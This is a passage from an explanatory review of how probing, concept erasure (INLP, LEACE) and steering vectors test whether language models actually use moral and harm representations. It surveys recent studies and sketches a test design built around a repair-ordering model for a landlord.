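3. Train a new probe on the result and project again.
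4. Stop when the newest probe is within one point of always guessing the most common value.
5. Run the rest of the model on the projected activations and compare its output with the original.

Each round of projection leaves the activations with fewer dimensions. In the example above, every activation lies on a single line after one projection, and a second projection along that line would turn them all into (0, 0). BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so they can lose more dimensions before this happens, but removing grammatical relations such as "subject" and "object" required removing 738 directions. These directions overlap, so fewer than 738 dimensions are lost, but the damage is still large.

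Damage on that scale could ruin the predictions regardless of which property was targeted, so Elazar and colleagues used two controls. The first removes the same number of random directions, and only damage beyond what this causes counts as evidence that the model uses the property. The second restores the property by attaching the correct label to each projected activation and retraining the part of the model that follows. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the loss.

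### Easy to probe, but not needed

They studied six properties, first in BERT's last layer with the word to be predicted visible in the input. In this setting, BERT predicts 94% of words correctly. All numbers in the table are percentages.

| Property | Most common value | Probe accuracy | Words right: property removed | Words right: random removal | Words right: property restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
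| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

The probe for phrase starts beats guessing by 26 points, while the one for named entities beats it by only 7. Yet word accuracy falls by 11 points when named-entity information is removed and does not fall when phrase-start information is removed. How well a property can be probed therefore does not predict how much the model relies on it. Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy and importance are practically uncorrelated across the six properties (p = 0.87). With only six data points, the test could detect only a very strong correlation,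 so the phrase-start result is better evidence.

A finding that a property is "not needed" applies only to the processing that follows its removal. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and removed information about where phrases start from layer 5 or 7 instead, final accuracy did fall a little. Hiding the word also changed the result for grammatical relations. Removing them left 4.67% of words correctly predicted, but removing random directions did the same, so by the paper's rule there is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations when the word is hidden.

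The errors suggest that the method can remove the information it targets. With the word hidden and information about the 12 part-of-speech tags removed, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In the examples Elazar and colleagues inspected, "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say". A model without part-of-speech information should make mistakes like these.

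### False positives and false negatives

A probe learns whatever helps it separate its training examples, which can include features that merely correlate with the property it is meant to detect. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use such features even when the property's own features would allow perfect accuracy. Training of the kind they analysed looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes, and using a correlated feature can widen that gap.

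Suppose that in the worked example, the first number in (3, 1) encodes harm and the second encodes price. A clean harm probe would have the direction (1, 0), and removing it would give (0, 1), leaving the price unchanged. If harmful messages in the training data also tended to be about expensive repairs, the probe might learn (0.6, 0.8) instead. Removing that direction changes the price from 1 to −1.08. A later layer that uses only price would then reverse its decision, and someone running an amnesic test would wrongly conclude that the layer had been using harm.

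Kumar and colleagues deliberately produced this error. They trained a classifier to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another, using only training data in which negation words could not help, so removing negation should not have affected it. But INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing unless negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data used for the removal. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On artificial sentences, where the classifier detected number words and the unwanted property was length, stopping when accuracy first dropped could leave the classifier more sensitive to length than it had been at the start.

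An amnesic test can also miss real use, because the model may still have the information in another form. INLP removes only what linear probes find, and later layers are nonlinear, so they may be able to use what remains. They can also rebuild a property from other positions in the text. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on subsequent layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. A model with several copies of harm information might lose one of them and behave as before.

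### Erasure in closed form

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) replaced the repeated training of probes with a formula. They proved that linear probes can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's average score for a class depends only on that class's average activation, so classes with equal average activations also have equal average scores. Because the usual training penalties are convex, varying the scores around that average cannot reduce the expected penalty.

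Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by mean squared distance. For two classes, its formula reduces to

h̃ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the difference between the two class averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the activations vary together. Every activation slides along δ, and the fraction determines how far. After the edit, the class averages differ by δ − δ = 0.

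Some information can remain despite the guarantee. Suppose three harmless messages have the values 0, 0 and 0, and three harmful ones have 1, 1 and −2. Both averages are 0, so a probe trained in the usual way learns nothing. But a simple cut-off at 0.5 classifies five of the six correctly, and a later layer that squares the values can separate the classes perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also notes that a linear score can rank examples better than chance, as measured by AUROC, even when the averages are equal. The AUROC in this example is 0.67. Averages that are equal over all messages can also differ within a subgroup, such as messages about expensive repairs.

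LEACE does not solve the correlation problem either. If harmful messages are longer than harmless ones, δ includes information about length, and the edit removes some of that information too. The only remedy is data in which harm and length are uncorrelated.

Later layers can rebuild an erased property, so Belrose and colleagues proposed concept scrubbing, which erases it at every layer. The method applies LEACE to the first layer, passes the edited activations to the second, fits a new eraser there, and continues to the last layer. They tried it with part of speech on seven models and measured prediction error in bits per byte of text. For LLaMA 7B, the error rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. For Pythia 12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting with word-piece frequencies alone. This is strong evidence that these models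 rely on part of speech, but part of speech applies to nearly every word. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts, and harm would be one.

### What later re-examinations changed

Later experiments did not support the size of INLP's effects. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. INLP removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE removed 17 and did the most at layer 11. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) then retested three of the six original properties with both controls, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any removal, and the table gives the percentage it still predicted correctly afterwards.

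| Property | INLP | Random, as many directions as INLP | LEACE | Random, as many directions as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random deletion, so it provides no evidence that BERT uses those properties. LEACE passed this control for all three, but its effects were much smaller. Removing grammatical relations with LEACE lowered performance by 7 points, compared with 85 for INLP. Mean projection, a simpler method that removes one direction per class based on the class averages, also passed, and its effects were between those of INLP and LEACE.

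These numbers strengthen the main finding of Elazar and colleagues. The 12-tag version of part of speech is the easiest of the three properties to probe, but removing it with LEACE affects the output least. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not get the data for phrase boundaries, so the clearest counterexample has not been tested with the better methods. However, INLP tends to exaggerate damage and found none there, so a gentler method is unlikely to find any.

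Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, question deletion itself. They edited BERT's information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then checked the result with separately trained probes. INLP scored only 0.33 out of 1 for completeness, a measure of how fully a method makes the intended change. A method that used the same kind of classifiers to reverse the property, turning singular into plural, scored 1.00 and disturbed other information only slightly more. They explain that the subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so the deleted state corresponds to no real input and is unlike anything the checking probes were trained on. It is also unlike anything BERT's later layers were trained on. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE, but the objection applies to any deletion.

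Evidence that doesn't depend on deletion supports the same conclusion. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* tracked 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models and measured what share of next-word prediction's sensitivity lay along each property's probe directions. Probe scores usually kept rising, but for several properties that share peaked early and then declined.

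### Has anyone erased a moral concept?

In the closest study, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), Liga, Yu and Magnini gave models phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and measured the preference for one verdict over another. Other phrases called for judgments by a different standard (prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence). In one layer of each of eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, they removed the direction associated with moral words or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of the eight, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral phrase by 2% to 11%, and affected the other phrases less or not at all.

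So a specifically moral representation contributes to the verdict, but only a little. Liga and colleagues got larger effects by removing ten attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention modules. This reduced the preference by a fifth to a quarter, but equally for moral and non-moral norms. A probe could therefore separate moral from non-moral text very accurately and still be detecting a representation that contributes little to the verdict.

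In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) built a morality direction from 48 good and 48 bad actions. Ordinary deletion had no reliable effect, so they subtracted the component twice, which reverses it. With the earlier numbers, that turns (3, 1) into (−0.12, −3.16), which scores −2.6 instead of the 0 that deletion would give. In Qwen2.5 7B, this reversal caused the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ratings to fall from 0.92 to 0.68. It also made the model better at rating grammar and prices, apparently because moral content had been distorting those ratings.

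Both studies measured judgments, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured choices in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They had Llama-3.1-8B divide 100 units of money between itself and a stranger. They prompted the model to be generous or selfish, then replaced the values of selected internal features in the generous condition with those from the selfish condition. Replacing one group of features reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a random set of the same size. But as Barez and colleagues explain, replacing information tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it.

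*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) deleted 45 of 256 neurons from a two-layer network trained on the Moral Machine dataset of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Agreement with the expected answers fell only from 92.1% to 90.8%. However, the network is not a language model, and deleting a set of neurons is not the same as erasing a concept. No published study appears to have erased a moral concept from a language model and then measured its choices.

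### Designing a test for harm

Behaviour alone can show whether danger affects the choices of the model that manages a landlord's repairs. A tester can replace the carbon monoxide leak with a harmless rattle and see whether the model still orders the repair. Erasing the representation that the probe reads can show whether danger affects the model's choices through that representation. Anyone offering the probe as evidence needs to know this, because the model might be using a different representation of harm from the one the probe reads.

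Researchers should erase the difference between dangerous and harmless faults, estimated from messages matched for price, length, urgency and emotional tone. They should erase it at every layer, because the words "carbon monoxide" are still in the input and later layers could reconstruct the difference from them. They should then test whether new probes, including non-linear ones, can still detect harm in the edited activations.

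The outcome to measure is a decision with a price, such as ordering a repair or leaving the fault alone, at prices from £50 to £5,000. The useful number is the harm gap: the percentage of dangerous faults repaired minus the percentage of matched harmless ones. The share of dangerous faults repaired would be misleading by itself, because a damaged model might order fewer repairs of every kind. With invented numbers, a clear positive result would look like this:

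| Condition | Dangerous faults repaired | Harmless faults repaired | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 90% | 30% | 60 |
| Harm erased | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| Random directions erased | 88% | 31% | 57 |
| Emotional tone erased | 84% | 32% | 52 |
| Harm erased, then restored | 87% | 32% | 55 |

The random control is easy to pass. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/2,048 of an activation's squared length, so deleting it barely changes the activation. The random edit should therefore change the activation as much as the harm edit does. A control that erases another property the model represents, such as emotional tone, is harder to pass.

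The restoration step needs to change for a moral test. Elazar and colleagues retrained the later part of the model with the correct labels attached, and for four of the six properties accuracy ended up above its original level. Retraining can evidently teach a model to use a label, so it could create the disposition under investigation. Adding the average harm component back to the activations of dangerous messages, without any training, would be safer.

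Two further checks would catch unintended damage from the edit. First, the edited model should still be able to state the flat number and the price. Second, the same procedure should not change the choices of another model trained to decide on price alone. INLP failed this second kind of check in tests by Kumar and colleagues.

| Result of erasing harm | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The gap shrinks, and the control edits leave it alone | In these situations, the choices depend on the erased representation |
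| The gap shrinks, but as much under the control edits | The edit damaged the model, or something correlated with harm mattered |
| The gap stays, and new probes find harm again | Inconclusive, since the model may be using another copy |
| The gap stays, and new probes find nothing | Danger affects the choice in a form that the probes cannot read |
| Moral verdicts change, but choices do not | The representation affects what the model says about harm and not what it does |

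The test would also need many messages. An effect the size of the one Liga and colleagues found, say a 5% reduction, would narrow a 60-point gap by 3 points. Detecting that with 80% probability would take about 5,000 messages of each kind if the edited and unedited runs were independent, and fewer if both runs used the same messages.

A model that cares only about the landlord's money, and repairs dangerous faults to avoid complaints, could produce even the first result in the table. The messages therefore need to include tenants who will never complain and faults that nobody will trace back to the landlord. If the model has no harm gap in those cases before any edit, it has failed the test of commitment, and there is no gap for erasure to remove.

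## Ethical-theory probes that read well but did not change judgments

Steering adds to a representation instead of erasing it, to see whether the output moves. Researchers choose a vector v, usually of length 1, and add it to the activations at one layer while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

α sets the size of the push, and a negative α pushes the other way. The later layers use h′ instead of h. In the landlord example, suppose v points from harmless faults towards dangerous ones. If the model orders repairs because a fault is dangerous, adding v while it processes text about a harmless rattle should make it more likely to order a repair.

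As with erasure, researchers compare v with random vectors of the same length. They may also check how much steering with v alters predictions on unrelated text. Steering with some moral directions changes a model's answers. In the next three studies, however, researchers could decode a property, but steering did not change the output as the decoding suggested.

### Five theories from one benchmark

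In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) asked whether models represent ethical theories separately or reduce them all to "good" and "bad". They probed six models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, on the ETHICS benchmark from *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). They turned every item in the benchmark's five parts into a question with two possible answers, A and B.

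| Part | What the model reads | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | A scenario with an excuse | Should this scenario occur? |
| Utilitarianism | Two scenarios, one more pleasant | Which is preferable? |
| Virtue | A behaviour and a character trait | Does this behavior reflect this trait? |
| Justice | A scenario | Is this scenario just? |
| Commonsense | A scenario | Is this morally acceptable? |

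For each part, Xu and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the right answer from the activation at the end of the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, the virtue probe reached 95% accuracy and the utilitarianism probe 84%. The researchers take this gap as a sign that the model encodes character more readily than consequences.

That conclusion depends on how accurate guessing would be on each part. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, drew their own sample from the virtue part, and 88.3% of its items had the same label. Xu and colleagues balanced the utilitarian labels by randomly choosing which position held the more pleasant scenario. If their virtue labels were as unbalanced as those in Huang's sample, the virtue probe beat guessing by only 7 points and the utilitarianism probe by 34, which would reverse the ranking.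 A probe can also answer the virtue question without a moral verdict, by recognising that "patient" fits a description of someone waiting calmly.

To compare the theories, Xu and colleagues tested each probe on the other four parts. The deontology probe classified 67% of the virtue items correctly, while the commonsense probe classified only 51% of the justice items correctly, which is about chance. They argue that if the model had a single good/bad direction, all the probes would have transferred equally well. They also found that the probes' confidence stayed high on items they misclassified.

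A change of question format could produce the same failures even if the model had only one moral direction. Suppose the commonsense probe scores acceptable scenarios at 2 and unacceptable ones at −2, and the wording of the justice prompts adds 5 to every score. Just scenarios then score 7 and unjust ones 3. The probe still ranks every just scenario above every unjust one, but it classifies them all as acceptable with a probability of at least 0.95, and is wrong about half the time. Reblitz-Richardson's probes showed this kind of shift on narratives. AUROC would reveal it, but Xu and colleagues measured transfer by accuracy.

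They then looked for a link to behaviour. For each scenario, they combined the deontology probe's probability p_d and the utilitarianism probe's probability p_u into a conflict score:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

The term c is a probe's confidence, which ranges from 0 at p = 0.5 to 1 at p = 0 or p = 1. If p_d = 0.95 and p_u = 0.10, the probes differ by 0.85 and the lower confidence is 0.8, so C = 0.68. If p_u were 0.45 instead, the lower confidence would be 0.1 and C would be only 0.05.

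Xu and colleagues took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores, had the model answer each one ten times with random sampling, and measured how evenly the answers split between A and B. Higher conflict went with less stable answers in all three models they report (r = 0.36 for Mistral 7B, 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 for Qwen-2.5 7B), so conflict accounts for 8% to 13% of the variation in stability. These figures are probably too high, because leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to inflate a correlation.

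It is also unclear what the score measures. The utilitarianism probe learned to predict which of two scenarios is more pleasant, so p_u = 0.9 means that scenario A is probably the more pleasant one. A deontology item does not have two scenarios to compare, so a gap between p_d and p_u there need not be a conflict between duty and welfare.

### Rewording, steering and difficulty

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran and published further checks that weakened their own interpretation. In the first, they reworded test scenarios without changing the meaning and compared the probes' predictions for the two versions. A probe that detects moral content should give nearly the same probability for both. The correlation was low (they give no figure), and they conclude that the probes partly rely on wording specific to the benchmark's templates.

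A probe that gave every sentence a probability of 0.9 would pass a test made only of paraphrases. A complete test also needs small edits that do change the moral status:

| Sentence | Edit | Reading of a good wrongdoing probe |
|---|---|---|
| He told the tenant the boiler was safe, knowing that it leaked | Original | High |
| Though aware of the leak, he assured the tenant that the boiler was fine | New wording, same act | Still high |
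| He told the tenant the boiler was safe, knowing that it had passed inspection | Similar wording, different act | Low |

The tester should also record the model's verdict on each version. If the model judges the reworded scenario differently, a change in the probe's reading may be correct. Xu and colleagues report consistency only for the probes.

As a second check, Xu and colleagues steered the models along the probe directions. This changed how often the models preferred A to B but did not improve their ethical accuracy, though the paper again gives no figures. Xu and colleagues conclude that the boundary the probes found has no causal link to moral reasoning.

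The test can't support that strong a conclusion for the utilitarian items, because the right answer is A in about half of them. Adding the same vector to every prompt will correct some answers and spoil roughly as many others, so accuracy would stay flat even if the vector meant "scenario A is better" and the model relied on that representation. Asking which scenario is *worse* would help, because a vector that means "scenario A is better" should then favour B, while one that stands for the letter A should still favour A.

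Third, Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty. A hard or ambiguous scenario could independently make the probes disagree and the answers unstable. If difficulty had a correlation of 0.6 with both probe disagreement and answer instability, it alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 between them, which is the entire effect in Mistral.

Xu and colleagues still regard the transfer pattern, the layer-by-layer accuracy curves and the overlap between theories as robust, because they involve no causal claim. These findings do hold as descriptions of how probes behave on ETHICS, but the interpretation that models have distinct representations of ethical theories is much weaker. Each part of ETHICS has its own format, and probes that detect formats would also transfer unevenly. Conflict is still correlated with unstable answers, but the cause is unknown.

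The paper used no control tasks with random labels, relying instead on three conditions fixed in advance: uneven transfer, prediction of unstable answers, and replication across model families. The probes satisfied all three but did badly on the paraphrase test, so these conditions are not enough to validate a moral probe.

### Best layers for reading and for steering

To study how models switch between ethical theories as they reason, Huang and colleagues had the models judge moral scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five theories: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism (the last two base morality on agreement). Linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B predicted this division from the activation at the end of the step.

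Huang and colleagues measured the error as KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted and actual divisions match. The best of the 81 layers was layer 63 in Llama, with an error of 0.123, and layer 17 in Qwen, with 0.137. A baseline that used only the step had errors of 0.159 and 0.165, so the probes reduced the error by about a fifth. The exact choice of layer hardly matters, since 26 Llama layers and 14 Qwen layers came within 0.005 of the best.

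The labels are a weak point because they come from a language model, GPT-OSS-120B. Three human annotators checked a sample, and the way they divided points among the theories had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the model's division. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because an annotator who gave every theory 20 points would have a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a division of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. The probe also reads the activation after the model has written the step, so it may be detecting the vocabulary that GPT-OSS-120B used to assign the points.

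To build a steering vector, Huang and colleagues subtracted the average activation in reasoning that drifted between theories from the average in reasoning that kept to one. They estimated the effect of adding this vector at 14 layers of each model. The largest estimated reductions in drift were 6.7% at layer 6 in Llama and 8.9% at layer 1 in Qwen, both far from the layers where probing worked best.

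But in this sweep, the model never ran on the edited activations. Huang and colleagues added the vector to stored activations and applied the probe from the same layer, so the result shows how the vector changes the probe's reading but not how it would affect later layers. They also used one vector, computed at the best probing layer, at every depth. They therefore call the estimates upper bounds and base no causal claim on them.

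They did steer the models during generation, at layers 63 and 17, and measured how much more accurate the consistent reasoning was than the drifting reasoning. With steering, this advantage grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen and fell from 1.3 to −0.2 in Llama. However, the steered models were compressed to 4 bits per weight and the unsteered ones were not, so compression could explain some or all of the change. The changes are also tiny. The consistent group had about 200 reasoning traces in each model, so a net change of about three answers there would be enough to produce either result.

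### A larger test without moral content

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested probe directions on a much larger scale, using Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies (checkpoints) from many points in training. It covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and eight checkpoints, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The tasks were controlled contrasts between answers, with no moral content, so the results are evidence about the method and not about moral representations. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every size and checkpoint.

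Xun then added the probe direction to the activations and measured e, the average change in the margin by which the designated answer beat its closest competitor. The comparison was with random directions of the same length at the same layer:

z = (e − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of those effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2, which Xun counts as no effect. Intervening more strongly did not produce an effect in those cases. Four of the five exceptions were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps. The one positive effect, in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, was gone at the next checkpoint. Chance alone would put about two of 48 results outside this range, so the exceptions deserve little weight.

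Many of the early null results are unsurprising, because the models could not yet do the tasks. At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's answer margins had an AUROC of 0.52 against the correct labels, barely better than guessing. The late results are more informative. By the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's answer margins had an AUROC of 0.97, so information about the correct label was clearly reaching the output, but steering along the probe direction still had no detectable effect (z = −0.56).

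Xun's explanation is that the output depends less and less on the component that the probe reads. Another possibility is that the model uses the same information along a different direction. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, since it compared the probe direction only with random ones. Xun also repeated the study on two sizes of OLMo-2 and found the same pattern at a smaller magnitude. This replication could count only as "weak" under rules fixed in advance, because it covered fewer than three sizes.

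Similar gaps between decoding and steering appear outside ethics. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), probes could detect whether a model's arithmetic reasoning was correct, but steering along the correctness directions brought no consistent improvement. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, the probe's confidence about an item did not correlate with the effect of steering on that item (r = −0.002).

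### Reading directions and writing directions

Such results do not show that the models don't use what the probes read, for a reason known from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a classifier can put large weights on measurements that contain no signal, because those measurements help it cancel noise in other measurements. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

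Their simplest example carries over to a harm probe. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is a harm signal s plus unrelated noise n, and the second is the noise alone:

h₁ = s + n
h₂ = n

A probe with weights (1, −1) computes h₁ − h₂ = s, so it reads harm perfectly. It gives h₂ as much weight as h₁, although h₂ alone contains no information about harm. Suppose the model's output is h₁ + h₂ = s + 2n. The output depends on s, since a harmful message raises it by 1. The table shows what happens when a researcher steers a harmless message that has s = 0 and n = 3.

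| Case | Activation | Probe reading | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless message | (3, 3) | 0 | 6 |
| Harmless message plus (1, −1) | (4, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| Harmless message plus (1, 0) | (4, 3) | 1 | 7 |
| Harmful message with the same noise | (4, 3) | 1 | 7 |

Steering along the probe direction raises the probe's reading to twice that of a harmful message but leaves the output at 6. A researcher who saw only this result would wrongly conclude that the model ignores harm. Adding (1, 0) instead gives the harmless message the same activation as the harmful one, and the output rises to 7.

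The direction (1, −1) is good for reading the signal, and (1, 0) is good for writing it. Haufe and colleagues call the first a filter and the second an activation pattern. For a single probe, multiplying its weights by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations gives the pattern, up to a scale factor:

a ∝ Σw

If s is 0 or 1 equally often, its variance is 0.25. If n is independent of s and has variance 4, then h₁ has variance 4.25, h₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. So Σw = (4.25 − 4, 4 − 4) = (0.25, 0), which points along (1, 0).

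A simpler way to find the same direction is to subtract the average activation of harmless messages from that of harmful ones. The noise has the same average in both groups, so it cancels and leaves (1, 0). When the output is a weighted sum of the activations, adding this difference in means changes the output by exactly the average difference in output between harmful and harmless messages. Steering must therefore change the output if the two groups' average outputs differ. This is only an approximation in real models, which have non-linear layers after the edit.

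The argument applies directly to Xun's null results, which came from probe weights. It applies less well to those of Xu and colleagues, who also used probe directions, because their vectors did move the output towards A or B. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a difference in means.

How often does it matter in practice? Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions between the two extremes:

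w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference in means, Σ_W is the within-class covariance, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for noise and gives a reading direction, while a very large λ leaves only Δμ. All the directions were compared at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to Δμ than those that worked best for probing.

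The loss in steering strength depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best reading direction steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means, while for sentiment it steered about equally well. The worked example is therefore an extreme case, since a reading direction often steers less effectively but seldom has to be useless. These directions come from a formula, and Sadeghi and Becker note that trained probes may differ.

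Shafran and Geva (2026) found a similar result in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, which tested 50 concepts in four models. The output was 26% more sensitive to movement along differences in means than along probe directions, and 38% more sensitive to movement along probe directions than along random ones. When they restricted probes to directions that affect the output, steering improved by 17% to 118% across models, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

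They also found that, as long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already the most likely. A better direction does not remove this limit. A harm vector may therefore have no visible effect on prompts that leave almost no room for a moral consideration in the answer, and a large effect on others.

Steering with a difference in means can also mislead, because the difference, like an erased direction, can include a correlated property such as price, and that property alone might change the model's decision. Probe directions sometimes steer well. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, found that the average of four probes steered effectively, but the direction that best separated the classes steered poorly.

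A null result is informative only if the intervention could have worked. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) included a check for this. Before relying on any null result, the researchers tried to steer the model towards a different answer by intervening at the position where it gives its answer. None of 400 answers changed. The researchers declared the steering experiment uninterpretable, following a rule they had set in advance, and drew no causal conclusion from it.

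### Nearly the same vector for rival theories

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026), a later study by the same first author, included such a check. Xu and Sun built vectors for Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and for act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. For each vector, they compared activations under an instruction to apply the theory with activations under a neutral instruction. They then steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models wrote answers to moral dilemmas. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each theory.

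As a check, asking for a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, with a gap of between 0.75 and 1 between the two changes. The steering vectors, by contrast, moved both scores in the same way. At the higher of two steering strengths, the two theories' vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in between a twentieth and a third of the matched pairs.

Xu and Sun also used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference of a chosen size. They decided in advance that 1/12 would be the smallest useful difference between the vectors. In the main experiment, the data ruled out a difference that large for every type of vector, at both strengths, in all three models.

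The geometry explains why. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part m and a part d that separates them:

v_Kant = m + d
v_util = m − d

Here the two vectors had a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90, so d, the part where they differed, accounted for only 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length. The part they shared resembled the vector for a request to apply some unspecified ethical theory. A logistic probe's weight vectors pointed almost the same way as the differences in means, so choosing a writing direction over a reading direction would not have solved the problem.

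Pushing along d alone worked better, recovering 25% to 40% of the effect of prompting at high strengths before answer quality suffered. So the models do have a direction that distinguishes the theories, but it is a small part of what the standard method extracts. The standard method did separate an optimistic from a pessimistic tone, so it can work when the two targets share less.

This also affects how to judge successful steering. *Where Paths Split* (2026) reports control over whether a model reasons from a deontological or a utilitarian perspective. It measures this by the probability that the model's next word names one or the other. Naming a theory is easier than applying it, and Xu and Sun give no credit for the name alone in their scoring.

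Xu and Sun extend the warning to probes: "a claim that a model holds a value needs the same discriminant check". A probe for harm, for example, might instead be tracking illegality or bad news. To check, a researcher would build a vector for each in the same way, then add them one at a time while the repair model reads about the rattle. If the bad-news vector made the model as willing to order a repair as the harm vector did, the harm vector's effect would be poor evidence that the model was responding to harm.

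## Moral-foundation directions that do change answers

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) built moral-foundation directions for 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Nearly all of the directions changed the models' ratings on a moral questionnaire. Seven of the models were base models, trained only to predict text. The other seven were the same models after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

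The categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, which links each moral concern to a different evolutionary problem. The six moral probes described earlier are also based on this theory, but Yu and colleagues use a version without liberty, which leaves care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

### One direction per foundation

Each foundation has more than 200 one-sentence scenes, some written by psychologists and the rest by a language model in the same style. In one care scene, a teenager laughs loudly as someone fumbles with their groceries. A sixth set, the control, contains breaches of social convention. At every layer, a foundation's direction is the difference between the mean last-token activation for its scenes and the mean for the control scenes, scaled to length 1.

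Both sets describe misbehaviour in single sentences of about 12 to 15 words, so the effects of format and of misbehaviour itself should largely cancel out. On a word-based sentiment score, loyalty scenes were more positive than the norm breaches and authority scenes were more negative, so the moral scenes were not uniformly more negative in tone. Seriousness is harder to rule out. Snickering at a cancer patient is worse than most breaches of etiquette, so all five directions may partly encode how bad an act is.

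To test the directions on ordinary writing, Yu and colleagues projected onto them Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation. They had not used these posts to build the directions. In the base models, all 35 combinations of model and foundation separated the labelled posts from comparison posts at the best layer, but the threshold for separation was an AUROC of only 0.55, and random scoring gives 0.5. The median AUROC across the seven models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed, the best cut-off for authority would classify about 58% of a balanced set of posts correctly. These figures overstate how well the directions work, because Yu and colleagues chose the best layer using the same posts. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, a third of the layers ranked the posts the wrong way round.

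### Moving the ratings

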